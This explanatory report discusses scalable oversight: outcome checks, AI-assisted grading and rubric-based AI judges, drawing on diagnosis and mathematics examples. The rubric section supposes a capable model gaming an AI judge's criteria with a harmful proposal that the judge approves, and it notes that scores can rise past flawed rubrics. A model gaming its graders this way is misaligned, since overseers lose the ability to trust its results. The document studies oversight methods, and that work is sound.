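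Human judgments can be bad for other reasons too. A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, to sabotage the training.

### Checking outcomes instead of asking experts

Developers don't need graders who outperform the model if they can get the right answer another way. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" discuss a case, ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. The hardest cases were 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose diagnoses were already known.

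박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* ("Better than a doctor"), reports that the system got 83% of these cases right. Physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from emergency departments, the system got 80% right and physicians got 47%.

If the physicians had graded the AI by comparing its diagnoses with their own, they would have rejected a correct diagnosis in at least 47% of the hard cases (the AI's 83% accuracy minus the physicians' 36%). Real graders would probably do better, because a physician can often recognize a good diagnosis that they hadn't thought of. Grading against the known diagnosis doesn't depend on that ability.

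The study doesn't show that AI is better than the best doctors. Its physicians were internists and generalists, and 박 mentions TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would handle such cases in a real hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not show how patients would fare. Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

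Mathematics has an even better check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). The work also covers a more general form of the hypothesis, which Kelly and colleagues cite as an example of models' progress.

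Experts still have to confirm that the statement being proved really is the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is far shorter than the proof, which the computer checks in full.

Even a perfect check covers only part of what people want from a proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who ran his own computer checks on this proof, also confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines. Lean accepts both versions, but people have a much better chance of learning something from the second, which is more than 200 times shorter.

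Most professional work has no check this good. If a bank rejects a deal because of its financial model, nobody finds out how the deal would have gone. Even outcomes that do become known may take years to emerge and depend partly on luck.

### Grading with AI help

If there is no outcome to check, experts might be able to grade work beyond their own ability with help from AI. Researchers test this with "sandwiching" experiments, so called because the model knows more than the non-experts who supervise it but less than the experts who check the result. In the procedure described in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-experts use an oversight method to supervise the model, and researchers measure how close they get to what experts would achieve. The experts don't help until the evaluation.

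In an early example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, participants did better with an unreliable AI assistant than either they or the assistant did alone. They had to notice when the assistant was wrong, which was easier than answering every question themselves.

In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to help its labelers find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To get training examples, it had people insert bugs into the code and describe them. Reviewers who used CriticGPT did better than those without it about 60% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but less often when a person worked with it.

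Helping human graders is harder when the AI already judges better than they do. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people and AI checking whether statements were true. Showing people the AI's verdict and explanation made them rely on it too much, while showing them only the evidence it had found worked better. Using the AI's judgments where it was confident and people's where it wasn't also improved results.

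*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) extends this approach to more kinds of task. It takes the majority answer from 20 attempts by GPT-5-mini and also has people answer, some with AI help. The researchers adjust the AI's and the person's confidence scores to match how often each is right, then use the scores to choose between their answers. If the AI is 55% likely to be right about an item and the person 80%, they use the person's answer.

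Combining human and AI judgments improves accuracy only while people and AI make different mistakes. Suppose an AI judge is right 90% of the time, and people are right about half of the items it gets wrong. Picking the right answer every time they disagree would raise accuracy to 95%. Once the judge is right 99% of the time, people can add at most one percentage point. They might still be worth paying if the remaining mistakes are dangerous.

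Another approach uses experts who can't answer the question. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), an expert only has to rule out one wrong option. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has, but can say that it isn't a heart condition.

These partial judgments are enough to estimate how often a model is right. Suppose each question has five options, and the one the expert rules out is equally likely to be any of the four wrong ones. If the model is right, it never picks the option that the expert ruled out. If it is wrong, it picks that option a quarter of the time. For K options, this gives:

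accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × (share of questions where the model picked the ruled-out option)

If the model picks the ruled-out option on 5% of questions, its accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%. This estimate is less precise than one from full answers, and matching that precision in this example would take almost five times as many judgments. The estimate also doesn't show which of the model's answers are right, and the method can't be used for tasks without a list of options, such as writing a legal memo.

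All of these experiments need a way to find out who was right. In sandwiching, experts who know more than the model decide that. When no such experts exist, researchers can still use the same methods, but they can't measure how well the methods work unless they have an outcome to check against.

Vendors' rules can also make it harder for experts to grade with AI help. Mercor bans using language models to complete projects, which could stop experts from using one even to look for mistakes. A developer that wanted experts to have this help would have to supply the tool itself and test whether it improved their judgments.

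### Standards that experts can state but not judge

In the third approach, which rubrics already follow, experts state the standard and AI does the judging. Mercor's APEX-Agents test uses this approach for 240 long tasks from professional services, and the AI judge checks the model's steps as well as the finished work, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*.

Whether a written standard can work for models that are better than the experts depends on whether it describes the goal or how to reach it. Any chess player can state that checkmate wins the game, and programs trained to win have become far better than any person. But if an average player wrote a rubric for good moves, such as bringing out the knights early and never giving up the queen, a program trained on it would lose points for a queen sacrifice that wins the game.

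Professional rubrics contain both criteria that prescribe steps and criteria that check the result. Microsoft says MAI-DxO avoids unnecessary tests and makes diagnoses at a much lower cost than existing systems, 박 reports. If a physician's rubric had required every test that a careful doctor would order, the system would have lost points for the tests it skipped. A criterion that names the correct diagnosis would not penalize the system for skipping tests.

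Having experts write rubrics for an AI judge to apply fails when the experts can't tell what a good result looks like. An economist can't state in advance the best response to a new kind of financial crisis, and may not recognize it when a model proposes it. The economist could still write a rubric based on what good proposals usually have in common, such as clear reasoning and attention to past crises. But a capable model could learn to meet those criteria with a proposal that would make the crisis worse, and the AI judge would approve it.

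### What this means for scalable oversight

Developers' spending on experts could mean that scalable oversight is still unsolved. If developers could reliably supervise work that people can't judge, they might have little reason to pay experts billions of dollars.

This reading overlooks that people can judge most of the work developers buy. A tax expert can tell whether an answer mentions Anna's deadline, and a careful generalist can check a schedule. Developers would need some of this work even with a perfect method for supervising superhuman models, because experts also supply facts that no model has. The reading also doesn't explain how models got better than generalist physicians at diagnosis, or how Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, before anyone had solved scalable oversight. Scalable oversight may well be unsolved, but the evidence has to come from tasks where people can't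 judge the result and there is no outcome to check.

A more optimistic reading is that AI judges that apply expert standards are already a working first version of scalable oversight. One expert's rubric can guide thousands of judgments, and the best AI judges apply clear criteria to long reports about as accurately as people do. Surge's models also improved on tests that other teams designed.

But those models were not better than the experts who wrote the rubrics, and people can judge the kind of work the models did. The optimistic reading doesn't explain how a developer would notice that the standard was wrong. If experts overlook the same problem when they write the training rubrics and the test, the model's score will rise anyway. Humanity's Last Exam had many wrong answers even though its questions were supposed to have clear, checkable ones. Mistakes in a rubric for open-ended work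 would be harder to find.

Cases with known diagnoses could help test this reading, because the diagnosis can replace the missing expert in a sandwiching experiment. Physicians who get about 36% of the cases right would write rubrics without knowing the diagnoses. Researchers would use an AI judge and those rubrics to train a model that starts out worse than the physicians, then compare its diagnoses on new cases with the known ones. If its accuracy reached well above 36%, the model would have learned from the physicians' standards to diagnose better than they can. If it stopped near 36%, that would suggest expert standards alone don't take models much beyond the experts, at least in diagnosis.
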